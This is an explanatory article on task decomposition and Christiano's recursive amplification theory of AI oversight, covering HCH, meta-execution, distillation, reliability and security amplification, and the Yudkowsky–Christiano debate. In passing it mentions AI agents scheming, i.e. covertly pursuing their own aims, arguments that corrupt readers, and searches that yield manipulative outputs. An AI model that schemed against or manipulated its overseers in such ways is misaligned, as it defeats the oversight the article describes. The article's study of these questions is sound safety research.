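# Task decomposability: which problems can be split among many solvers, and the theory of recursive amplification

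## What makes a task decomposable

Task decomposition is the practice of splitting a task into smaller ones, giving those to different solvers and combining their results. Farm workers do this when they divide up a field to harvest, and firms do it when they divide work among departments. Programmers made it a technical subject in the 1960s and 1970s, when programs had become too large for one person to write. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers now assign many agents (language models that work in steps, use tools and react to the results) to one job, and safety researchers hope that people could supervise very capable systems by reviewing their work one piece at a time.

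Some tasks can be split among several people without losing anything important. To multiply 47 by 36, one person can work out 40 × 36, another 7 × 36, and a third can add the results. Other tasks lose something essential when they are split. A joke probably won't be funny if ten people each translate one phrase of it.

A subtask is a piece of the work that goes to one solver with its own instructions, and recombination is combining the subtasks' results into one. A solver's context is the information it can see while working. Two subtasks are coupled to the degree that the right answer to one depends on the answer given to the other. An interface is whatever the solvers agree on in advance or pass to one another. In a handoff, one solver passes unfinished work to the next, usually as a summary. Coordination cost is the time, money or computation spent on dividing, communicating, merging and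 checking.

### Why people split tasks

The most familiar reason to split a task is to finish it sooner. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing software projects, observed that workers and months are interchangeable only when the workers do not need to communicate with each other, as in reaping wheat. Ten reapers may clear in one day a field that would take one reaper ten days, but they do nothing that one reaper could not do with more time.

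A more ambitious aim is to do what no single solver can. This is the aim behind factored cognition, the hypothesis that many solvers can do hard thinking together even if each sees little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, gives the example of a person with 15 minutes, a computer and a question about an unfamiliar field of physics. That person will probably fail alone. The example then allows the person to delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies, each with 15 minutes of its own. Ought uses the term amplification for making a weak solver stronger by letting it call copies of itself.

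People also split a task so that a weaker judge can check the work. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a language model to summarise short stretches of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. Human labellers could judge each step without having read the novel. Judgements from people who had read it all would have cost over 50 times as much per item of training data.

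A task may suit one of these aims and not another. Passages deep in a novel can make little sense without what came before, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model its summaries of earlier passages. Each judgement stays small, but later passages must wait for earlier ones, so much of the speed that splitting could have brought is lost. Conversely, ten translators will finish a contract sooner than one, but splitting the work doesn't make it any easier to check for a client who cannot read the language.

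### What a split needs

Whatever the aim, a task is decomposable only if someone can state each subtask briefly, the subtasks depend little on one another, the results can be recombined, and someone can notice a bad piece.

Subproblems can be hard to state briefly. In the design that Ought presented in 2018, each worker sees one question, plus the answers to any subquestions they choose to ask, and has perhaps 15 minutes. Long material is manageable, because a question about a novel can include a pointer that lets the worker open only the part they need. Understanding built up over time is harder to pass on. Ought's example is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has developed concepts and rules of thumb by solving many simpler problems, and Ought had only a tentative idea of how to write all that out for newcomers with 15 minutes each.

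Combining the results can be trivial, as with the multiplication, or it can take more work than solving the pieces. As a rule of thumb, Brooks scheduled one sixth of a software project for writing code and one quarter for testing the system once all its components were ready. A board that has to weigh ten advisers' reports, each on one aspect of a merger, may find the decision almost as hard as before.

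Splitting a task into independent pieces may not help unless solvers can tell when a piece is wrong. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Herbert Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 100^10 combinations blindly needs on average half of them, or fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs on average only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The correct setting of each dial is independent of the others in both safes, but without the clicks, ten burglars working on one dial each could make no progress because they couldn't tell whether any single dial was right.

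Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, turn this into a rule for AI agents, which they call contract-first decomposition. An agent should delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the result precisely, and should split the subtask again if the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. The rule assumes that repeated splitting eventually produces subtasks that can be verified precisely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When the task is to establish whether a new AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing its own aims, one subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and experts may disagree about that however finely the rest of the task is split. The paper argues that decomposition still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole.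 That seems too optimistic when every judgement has to be right, because twenty independent judgements that are each 95 per cent reliable will all be correct only about 36 per cent of the time.

### Coupling and near-decomposability

Coupling and sequence are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. Subtasks are sequential when one cannot start until another has finished, and parallel when they can run at the same time. A laboratory has to grow a culture before it can read the culture's DNA, but the team reading the DNA needs little besides the sample, so the work is sequential with little coupling. Two authors writing alternate chapters of a detective story can work at the same time, even though their chapters are tightly coupled. The two properties also limit a project in different ways. In Brooks's account, the sequential constraints determine how many months a project takes,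 and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people it can use.

Anyone dividing coupled work can handle the coupling in a few ways. The coupled decisions can stay together in one subtask. The solvers can settle them beforehand by agreeing on an interface. One solver can finish first and pass the result to the next, which makes the work sequential instead of parallel. Or the solvers can communicate as they work, though Brooks held that in software the effort of communicating quickly outgrows the effort saved by dividing the work. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a level of complexity below which doing a task directly takes less effort than delegating it with the negotiation and verification they recommend.

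Complete independence is rare, but Simon's weaker notion of near decomposability covers far more cases. A system is nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After some hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

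Let T_i be the temperature of cubicle i, and r_ij the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. For cubicles of equal size, in suitable units, the usual equation of heat flow is

dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i).

If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries in the table of the r_ij fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and all other entries are no bigger than some small number ε. In the short run, each room settles almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one temperature per room is enough to describe how the building will behave.

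In divided work, the room corresponds to a subtask and the thermometer reading to the report its solver sends out. If a task has this structure, people can work alone for long stretches and occasionally exchange short summaries. Otherwise, the summaries leave out things the others need. Simon noticed the same loss in outlines, which can show how chapters relate to each other and how the parts of each chapter relate, but not how a detail in one chapter relates to a detail in another.

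Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. His reason was that complex things form faster from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers who must put down their work whenever the telephone rings. One builds from subassemblies of about ten parts, which hold together when he stops. The other loses the entire unfinished watch at each call. If a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker needs thousands of times as long.

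Simon also allowed that there may be important systems that lack this structure and escape our notice, because following them would overtax our memory and computation. Any survey of successful divided projects calls for similar caution, because work that nobody could divide may never have become a project.

### Where to cut

The choice of where to divide a task can create or remove coupling between its parts. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this with a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For example, the line "blue sky today" also yields "sky today blue" and "today blue sky".

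Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program along its flowchart, with one module (for him, a work assignment) for input, one for shifting, one for alphabetising, one for output and one to control the others. All of them then rely on the exact format in which the computer's memory holds the lines, so if the characters are later packed differently, every module has to change. Parnas's alternative gives the storage of lines a module of its own. The other modules obtain, say, the third character of the second word of line 8 through a function call that doesn't depend on the format, so the same change affects only the storage module.

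Parnas's rule is to first list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then hide each one inside a single module. Separate groups can also start work earlier, because they only have to agree on the names and parameters of some functions, whereas the flowchart version requires them to design complex tables together. Parnas pointed out that the finished program could be identical under both divisions. How well a task decomposes therefore depends partly on how it is divided, so a failed split does not prove that the task was indivisible.

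Parnas had only modest evidence for the second design. The index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, the design had worked in a class project, and he described his view that it was easier to understand as a subjective judgement. He also warned that it would run more slowly without special tools, because control passes between modules so often. The larger difficulty is that the rule requires foresight, and in research the decisions most likely to change are often ones that nobody has identified yet.

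### Ten translators and a glossary

Ten translators share a manual with 200 recurring technical terms, each of which has two acceptable renderings. If they choose independently and evenly, the probability that all ten agree on a given term is 2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512, since they could agree on either rendering. The expected number of terms on which all ten agree is therefore 200/512, or about 0.4. Any two translators will differ on about 100 terms.

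Each chapter of a manual can be faultless when read alone, yet a mechanic may find "valve" in one chapter and "tap" in another and wonder whether they are the same part. Tasks with this kind of coupling can't be reliably done or checked one piece at a time.

If one person first writes a glossary with a single rendering for each term, the chapters become independent as far as terminology goes, and all ten translators can work at once. One person makes the 200 choices once, in the interface, instead of ten people making them separately inside their subtasks. However, the translators have to wait while that person goes through the manual for terms, and they all have to consult the glossary as they work.

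Translation agencies face the problem when a project needs more than one translator for each language. *Managing complex translation projects through virtual spaces* (2008) describes one such project, a large United Nations report that a contractor had to deliver in several languages within three weeks. Builders of translation software have arrived at similar remedies. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), an entry in a machine-translation competition, splits documents into chunks of roughly 500 words and supplies each chunk with only the glossary entries that occur in it, which keeps the interface small. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026) instead uses a handoff, passing a running ledger of names and technical terms from each chunk to the next. This handles terms that nobody listed in advance, but the chunks must be translated in order, and only informal observation supports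 the claim that it keeps names consistent.

Even a good glossary can fix too many word choices. In the competition documents, one object often had several names, but the glossary prescribed a single translation for all of them, so "a steel wheel (or steelie)" became the Polish for "a steel wheel (or a steel wheel)". An occasional oddity like this is acceptable in a manual. Translators of a novel would also have to agree on how each character speaks and on every phrase in the first chapter that returns in the last, and an interface that covered all of this might be as long as the book.

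### How far it can go

Medical research, drafting a law and assessing an AI system's safety all involve some coupling that a glossary could remove and some that it could not. Nobody can tell the proportions from a description of the problem. In 2018 Ought asked, "How decomposable is cognitive work?" Workers who answer one another's small questions can together carry out any algorithm, so Ought narrowed the question to whether people who each see a fragment for a few minutes can come up with the right algorithm. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed, and five years later *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

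Four kinds of evidence can help show how far people can decompose important problems. Proofs can establish what a divided system could achieve in principle, but only for idealised solvers. Mathematical models can locate the point where the work of coordination cancels the gain from dividing a task, if their assumptions about coupling are right. Experiments with people and AI models measure real solvers, but usually on tasks short enough to repeat. Records of large projects cover important work, but they hardly ever include the same project repeated by an undivided team.

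## Recursive amplification and its formal terms

Proving anything about a divided system requires an exact description of it. Most of the theory builds on a description that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out in 2016 and later worked on at OpenAI. He wanted to train AI systems for tasks that no person can judge directly. Fully defining good behaviour for such a system seemed hopeless to him, so he looked for a repeatable procedure that turns any solver into a somewhat better one.

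Christiano's opening example is a machine, A, that cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with 20 seconds and access to A asks it how to measure solubility. A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano writes A⁺ for the person and the machine working together. A supplies all the chemistry, while the person chooses the subquestions and compares the results.

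### Policies, reachability and obstructions

A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input. Amplification takes a policy A and produces a policy A⁺, using any number of copies of A, a person, and whatever tools the person has. A⁺ has to be better than A, but it can be far slower. In Christiano's example, A takes one second and A⁺ takes a day, so A⁺ could use 86,400 copies of A even if they ran one after another.

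Christiano compares policies using a preference ordering, where A ⪰ B means that we are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation likely to arise in practice. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. For example, if one policy is better at chemistry and another at history, neither is ⪰ the other.

He also fixes a class of policies, 𝒜, that we can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C is reachable from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜

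B₀ = A, B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ = C, with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every step.

The chain can't simply run from A to A⁺ to A⁺⁺, because A⁺ takes a day and usually lies outside 𝒜. At each step someone has to find a fast policy that is no better than A⁺ and amplify that one instead. One reader pointed out that the worse of two policies might give the better result when amplified, and that the definition gives no method for choosing which one to amplify.

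The natural starting point is the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing. Its amplification ∅⁺ is whatever the person can do without help. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and a higher part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified to be at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Suppose that policies differ only in the longest proof they can find, and that amplification doubles this length up to a maximum of 100 lines. A policy that starts at 3 lines goes to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and then 100, where it stays. The policies that manage at most 100 lines form 𝓛, and the rest form 𝓗.

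A policy is unreachable from a starting policy exactly when an obstruction separates the two. If some policy is unreachable, the starting policy and everything reachable from it form a set 𝓛, and everything else forms a set 𝓗. This split is an obstruction, because if some B in 𝓛 had B⁺ ⪰ C for a C in 𝓗, adding C to the end of B's chain would make C reachable. Conversely, any chain from 𝓛 to 𝓗 must at some step go directly from a policy in 𝓛 to one in 𝓗, which an obstruction rules out. Christiano therefore wanted researchers to look both for procedures that reach more policies and for obstructions that show when no more are reachable.

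### What repeated amplification converges to

Let H stand for the behaviour of the person together with every tool except A. An amplification procedure is then a recipe F that uses H and A as ingredients:

A⁺ = F(H, A).

Leaving speed aside, repeated amplification of the trivial policy gives

∅⁺ = F(H, ∅), ∅⁺⁺ = F(H, F(H, ∅)), and so on.

Since ∅ does nothing, each of these computations is effectively built from H alone. The computation needed to run the expressions grows exponentially, but they remain easy to write down.

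It is easy to see why the answers settle if H always reacts in the same way to the same information. Say that a question has depth 0 if H answers it without asking anything, depth 1 if H asks only questions of depth 0, and so on. After one round of amplification, every depth-0 question has its final answer, because the copies play no part in it. After two rounds, the same holds for depth 1, since the answers to the subquestions no longer change. A question of depth n has its final answer after n + 1 rounds. Christiano's own statement is that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a policy Ω that amplification leaves unchanged:

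Ω = F(H, Ω).

Nobody could compute Ω, but it puts a ceiling on the whole procedure. Anything that Ω cannot do is unreachable.

Ω is very similar to HCH, which is short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The post *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

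The definition doesn't determine a unique answer when questions can be passed on forever. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs who each repeat the answer they receive, so any answer satisfies the equation. A commenter under *Humans Consulting HCH* worried about a worse case, in which the machine returns an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique in such cases and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work. Another commenter suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only the questions that are too complicated. A mathematician would ask for three lemmas, and the copy working on each lemma might ask for three more. This process terminates if the pieces get simpler, although different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

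A real system can only approximate HCH. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model trained to imitate its own amplification reaches HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time. Christiano also defined more modest versions, such as HCHᴾ, which is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

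### From a hint to a shared memory

So far F could be any recipe. Christiano offered several, each of which removes a limit of the one before.

The simplest scheme uses two copies of A. When an input arrives, one copy reads it and writes a hint for the other, the leader, which reads the input and the hint and then acts. Together, the two copies have twice as much time to think as a single A, and even a mediocre hint may be better than none.

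In the next version, the leader can create any number of subagents and ask them questions. The hint is the special case of one subagent and one question. Only the leader can delegate, so A must be able to answer every subquestion alone. Christiano then removes this restriction by letting every subagent create its own subagents, which turns a single layer of helpers into a tree.

A tree still has trouble with anything too long for one message. Christiano addresses this by letting messages contain pointers to other agents. To pass on a list of a million numbers, for example, one agent can hold the first number and a pointer to a second agent, which holds the next number and another pointer. A message then only needs to point to the first agent. The leader may also copy itself, so that it doesn't have to explain useful context it has already built up.

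The last recipe adds a large external memory. The input goes into this memory, and the leader receives only the input's location. Agents can run programs on the memory and point to places in it, so an agent can ask whether the data at a given location look random without copying the data into the question.

These additions matter most for knowledge that takes longer to acquire than the time one copy has. Christiano's test case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of a person who has never learned calculus, with each copy having only one day. It might be that no copy could understand the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem. A commenter later asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had a day and could ask ten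 questions of the next level. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million years of work. Christiano guessed that going from no calculus to general relativity was roughly what such a tree could do, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, people only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and share a memory, which would let them carry out any computation. Zhu expected weak HCH to struggle to design a rocket if its members didn't know calculus. Strong HCH might store the growing body of knowledge in its memory while members work on it like ants in a colony, though Zhu was unsure how this would work in detail.

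### Meta-execution

Christiano later turned the shared-memory approach into a concrete design, which he called meta-execution. Agents work through a decision one small operation at a time, so no single agent has to make the whole decision.

Everything in the design is a message, made of text and pointers to other messages or agents. The process starts with a message such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the bracketed words are pointers. An agent sees this sentence but not what the pointers refer to. It can follow a pointer, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. If the input is a long contract, one agent might ask another for the payment clauses, then pass a third agent a pointer to them without reading the contract.

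Two rules keep this manageable. The first is that messages and agents never change once they exist. When an agent answers a question, the result is a new agent who remembers the exchange, and the original remains available without that memory. Agents therefore don't have to worry that another agent has changed what a pointer refers to. The second rule is that every agent has a limited budget of operations. The first agent might get a billion, and every look and every message uses one. An agent who asks a question must hand over part of its budget with it, and an agent whose budget runs out must reply at once, even if only to report that it needs more. The budget prevents an infinite tower of Hughs because each delegation leaves fewer operations.

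### Universality

Recursive amplification doesn't help if the copies are too limited. Christiano calls a solver universal if enough copies of it, organised in this way, could become arbitrarily capable. According to Zhu, Christiano thought that chimpanzees are not universal but that most humans above some level of intelligence are.

Zhu supports the idea by supposing that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes a person at most 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need at most 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. If extra time stops compensating for lower ability at any one of these drops, there is an obstruction at that point and the conclusion doesn't follow.

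Christiano's more formal attempt, *Towards formalizing universality*, concerns oversight. To supervise a powerful AI system, a group of copies should know everything useful that the system knows. The post compares the group's beliefs, learned by asking it, with the beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the system from its behaviour. For instance, a chess program's moves might imply that it expects Black to win a certain line.

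Write 𝔼¹[X] for the group's estimate of some quantity X, 𝔼²[X] for the system's estimate, and 𝔼 for the expectations of an outside evaluator. The group dominates the system, in the evaluator's eyes, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The evaluator still trusts the group's estimate over the system's after learning both. If the group estimates a 2 per cent chance that a bridge will fail and the system estimates 30 per cent, the evaluator still puts the chance at 2 per cent.

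No fixed group could dominate every computation, since some computations will always be more sophisticated than the group. The definition instead uses a family of groups, A[C], where the group can grow with the computation C it has to match. The family is "ascription universal" if A[C] dominates C for every C. Christiano hoped that A[C] could be only slightly more powerful than C. A group that dominates C would be hard for C to fool, because an evaluator who trusts the group over C does not expect C to succeed in tricking it.

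Whether Paul can accept a group as universal depends on who judges its arguments. If Alice does, he can accept it only if he believes that she knows everything he knows. *Towards formalizing universality* presents the definition as preliminary, and Christiano thought none of the practical systems he listed would satisfy it without additional mechanisms.

### Alternating amplification with distillation

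A universal solver could still be unaffordable. Suppose that each question leads to five subquestions and that the tree goes ten levels below the top. The number of calls is

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = (5¹¹ − 1)/4 = 12,207,031.

If each call took one second and the calls ran one after another, answering a single question would take 141 days. With one more level, it would take nearly two years.

Distillation avoids this by training a fast model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. The next round amplifies the fast model, so each answer needs only one step by the person and five calls, however deep the equivalent tree is. If each round trained on 100,000 of these answers, ten rounds would take about 6 million steps, roughly half as many as answering one question with the full tree, plus the computation for training. The final model could then answer any number of questions with one call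 each. In terms of reachability, distillation is the search for a policy in 𝒜 close to A⁺.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method with four processes running at once:

1. A person H answers sampled questions with help from the current model X. For each question, H asks a fixed number of subquestions, X answers them, and H writes a final answer. The system records every step.
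2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's choice of subquestions and H's way of combining the answers.
3. H′ takes over the person's role and produces many more questions and answers with the help of X.
4. X learns to predict those answers directly.

At the start X answers at random, and the person can get only simple questions right. Once X learns to answer these, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, so X keeps learning from answers a little better than its own. H′ spares the person most of the work, because learning to split questions should take fewer examples than learning to answer them. The paper tested the loop only on algorithmic puzzles, with a program in the person's place.

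The tree is used only to produce training data, so the finished model X need not split problems and may learn to treat each one as a whole. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together.

The method resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by using a search to improve on its neural network's moves and then training the network to imitate the search. Go's rules determine who won, but a question about economic policy has no such external check, so the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how the person combines the pieces. The model would therefore learn any errors in the person's method.

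Distillation also loses some capability each time. In Zhu's account, the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified version of the old one. Zhu says that imitation alone would let many small distortions build up over 100 rounds, and that Christiano relied on further training to keep the new model trustworthy. In this training, the amplified system inspects and rewards the new model. One reader of Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

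### Reliability amplification

Errors accumulate even if distillation is perfect, as they did with the twenty judgements that all had to be right. When an answer depends on ten calls and any error makes it wrong, each round of amplification multiplies a small error rate by about ten.

Christiano's countermeasure, reliability amplification, builds a more reliable solver out of several less reliable ones. If three copies each err independently with probability 10 per cent, a majority of them is wrong with probability

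3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. For a small error rate ε the result is roughly 3ε². If a vote among three copies follows each tenfold increase, the rate goes from ε to about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε starts below 1/300. A rate of 0.1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent rises to nearly 3 per cent and keeps getting worse.

Voting also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem. Suppose that amplification adds Δ′ to a solver's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ and divides the error rate by R. Undoing the damage to reliability takes log R′/log R rounds of voting, so the whole cycle makes progress only if

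Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Christiano found it quite plausible that some procedure meets this condition, but not certain.

A simple majority vote doesn't work when good answers differ. Three sensible plans for a city's buses, for example, may have nothing in common. Christiano proposed that the three copies talk, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. This works only if sound copies can recognise one another's good ideas. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell them apart, no vote will bring the error rate below 1 per cent. On a long task, the copies must also agree on a shared plan. Otherwise, choosing one copy's first step commits the group to following that copy for the rest of the task.

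The gain disappears if the copies make the same mistakes. If all three copies are wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions too. Partial overlap also reduces the gain. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but half of its errors are on questions that fool every copy, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding voters cannot bring that below 5 per cent. Copies of one model are especially prone to shared mistakes because they have the same training.

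Christiano proposed a separate remedy for shared errors, called security amplification, which relies on meta-execution. A clever argument might corrupt anyone who reads it in full, but if each copy sees only a very simple fragment, no copy may ever read the whole argument. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million simple messages would contain nothing able to corrupt a careful reader, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He accepted that some abilities would suffer. For example, a group will translate a sentence less well if nobody in it reads the whole sentence.

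### Three advantages over a human team

Organising copies of a model looks much like managing staff, which often goes badly, but Christiano and colleagues gave three reasons why the copies should be easier to manage.

Splitting a task among copies of a model only has to improve the answer a little. A 10 per cent improvement would not justify paying ten people instead of one, but a model can still learn from it. The paper's example is a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. Some copies estimate costs, others look at who would gain or lose from each route, and a person weighs up the results. Even a clumsy division could produce a better answer than a snap judgement. If every round kept its full 10 per cent gain, 25 rounds would multiply performance by almost 11. But if a 10 per cent loss in distillation followed each gain, the model would end each round slightly worse than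 before.

The copies also don't have to work at the same time. Each can start when the previous one has finished, so sequential subtasks cause no difficulty. Coupling does cause difficulty, because a later copy may discover that an earlier decision was wrong and has to be redone.

Finally, the copies have no careers or rival interests, because their training rewards them only for solving the problem they are given. Their manager would not have to deal with office politics, but misunderstandings could still occur. Christiano and colleagues argued that human organisations often outperform individuals despite all these handicaps, and left a convincing demonstration with realistic tasks to later work.

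### The random-function obstruction

Christiano also constructed a case in which amplification provably fails. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person at one bit per second and hear their answer.

Let the amplification procedure last N seconds, and let 𝓛 be the set of policies that someone could carry out knowing f only for strings of up to N bits. If a policy A is in 𝓛, running copies of A requires no other values of f. The person takes part for at most N seconds and hears at most N bits, so their contribution requires no other values either. A⁺ is therefore also in 𝓛, and so is every later amplification. No number of copies or rounds will yield the value of f for a string of N + 1 bits, even though the person could give it after listening for one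 more second.

Two copies can determine whether a string of 100,000 bits contains an odd number of ones by checking half of it each, since the total is odd only if exactly one half has an odd number. A random function cannot be computed this way, because its value for the whole string is unrelated to its values for the halves. A longer procedure raises the limit but does not remove it.

Whether this matters depends on what f contains. If f is only noise, any other noise would do as well. If it encodes fine details of what the person values, Christiano thought losing them would be tolerable, because an AI system could still understand that people want to avoid disasters and remain in control, and could learn the details from them later. One reader doubted this, since a system with a crude idea of what counts as terrible might do something terrible early on. Christiano thought the worst case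 was that f holds knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An experienced doctor might recognise an illness from months of watching a patient but be unable to explain how. An amplified system without that knowledge could lose out to a rival that learned it directly from data.

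## The dispute over what amplification can reach

The random function in Christiano's proof is not something any human brain contains, so critics of recursive amplification have looked for obstructions in ordinary intellectual work. Christiano had suggested one with his example of the relativity textbook. He thought the most interesting obstruction was an idea slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand, and that the usual ways of collaborating mostly do not address it.

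### Ideas too large for one worker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued the same point with an example. He imagined clever copies that each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the table has 10¹² entries. Hessian-free optimisation uses the information in the table without ever writing it out. If g(w) is the slope at the current parameters w, and v is a direction in which they might move, then for a small number ε

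Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)]/ε.

Two calculations of the slope therefore replace a table of a trillion entries. A copy who knows algebra could evaluate this formula if given it in a message. Coming up with the formula is much harder, because it requires understanding what the table is for and noticing that the difference between two slopes can replace it. Beginners can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky saw no metaphor that would explain the whole method well enough for them to use it in a design. He thought that even if one existed, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

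Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far cognitive work decomposes, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running experiments. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time, so he couldn't test Yudkowsky's own example, and he didn't know what other task Yudkowsky would accept as equally hard.

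The example fails as a proof of impossibility, because copies with a shared memory can carry out any computation, including running a program more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky excluded this solution from the start, because the copies would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He claims more narrowly that the copies cannot reach the idea while understanding what they are doing. He didn't prove this, and Christiano didn't describe how they would do it.

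The textbook is a fair test because any amplification procedure that can produce the book also specifies how copies of the person could write it together, so nobody can design the procedure without designing the collaboration. Christiano suggested starting with a task that might be easier to study, in which the copies only evaluate an expert's argument. He thought the difference in difficulty between evaluating and constructing arguments was probably superficial, because people who can evaluate arguments together can also construct them together.

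A language model trained on a large share of all published text already knows calculus, so the example of copies who don't know it describes such a model poorly. The same difficulty would return with any idea that is new to the model and too large to fit in one context.

### Well-meaning workers who cannot see the whole

Yudkowsky excluded mechanical computation because the copies' alignment, or intention to do what people want, would have no influence over it. Christiano had described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, an English speaker who understands no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Yudkowsky observed that this person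 also has no way to order the food he likes.

A thousand kind people could run a computer program by hand, each updating a few symbols. If the program plans a robbery, their kindness makes no difference. Letting them change any symbol they disapprove of doesn't help, because they can't tell which symbols relate to the robbery.

This is a sound argument against assuming that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. Christiano agreed, but said his approach did not rest on that assumption. He thought a system becomes misaligned through particular kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores highest by some standard). He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and then repeat the process.

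Suppose the copies have to write an appeal for a charity. They could ask one another what readers need to know and write that down, or they could generate a million versions and keep the one that gets the most approval. The winning version might be manipulative even though nobody intended it to be. Yudkowsky expected any search much cleverer than the copies to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that aligned agents could carry out such a search and that amplification works only if it can do without one. His answer therefore holds only if he is right that hard problems can be split into steps that people understand.

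Other participants in the debate pointed out that engineers do build enormous systems from understandable pieces. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a semiconductor factory has billions of components. However, a kernel developer can spend years learning how the parts fit together. The example shows that a very large system can remain understandable to people with that much time. Keeping it understandable to people who have a day is much harder.

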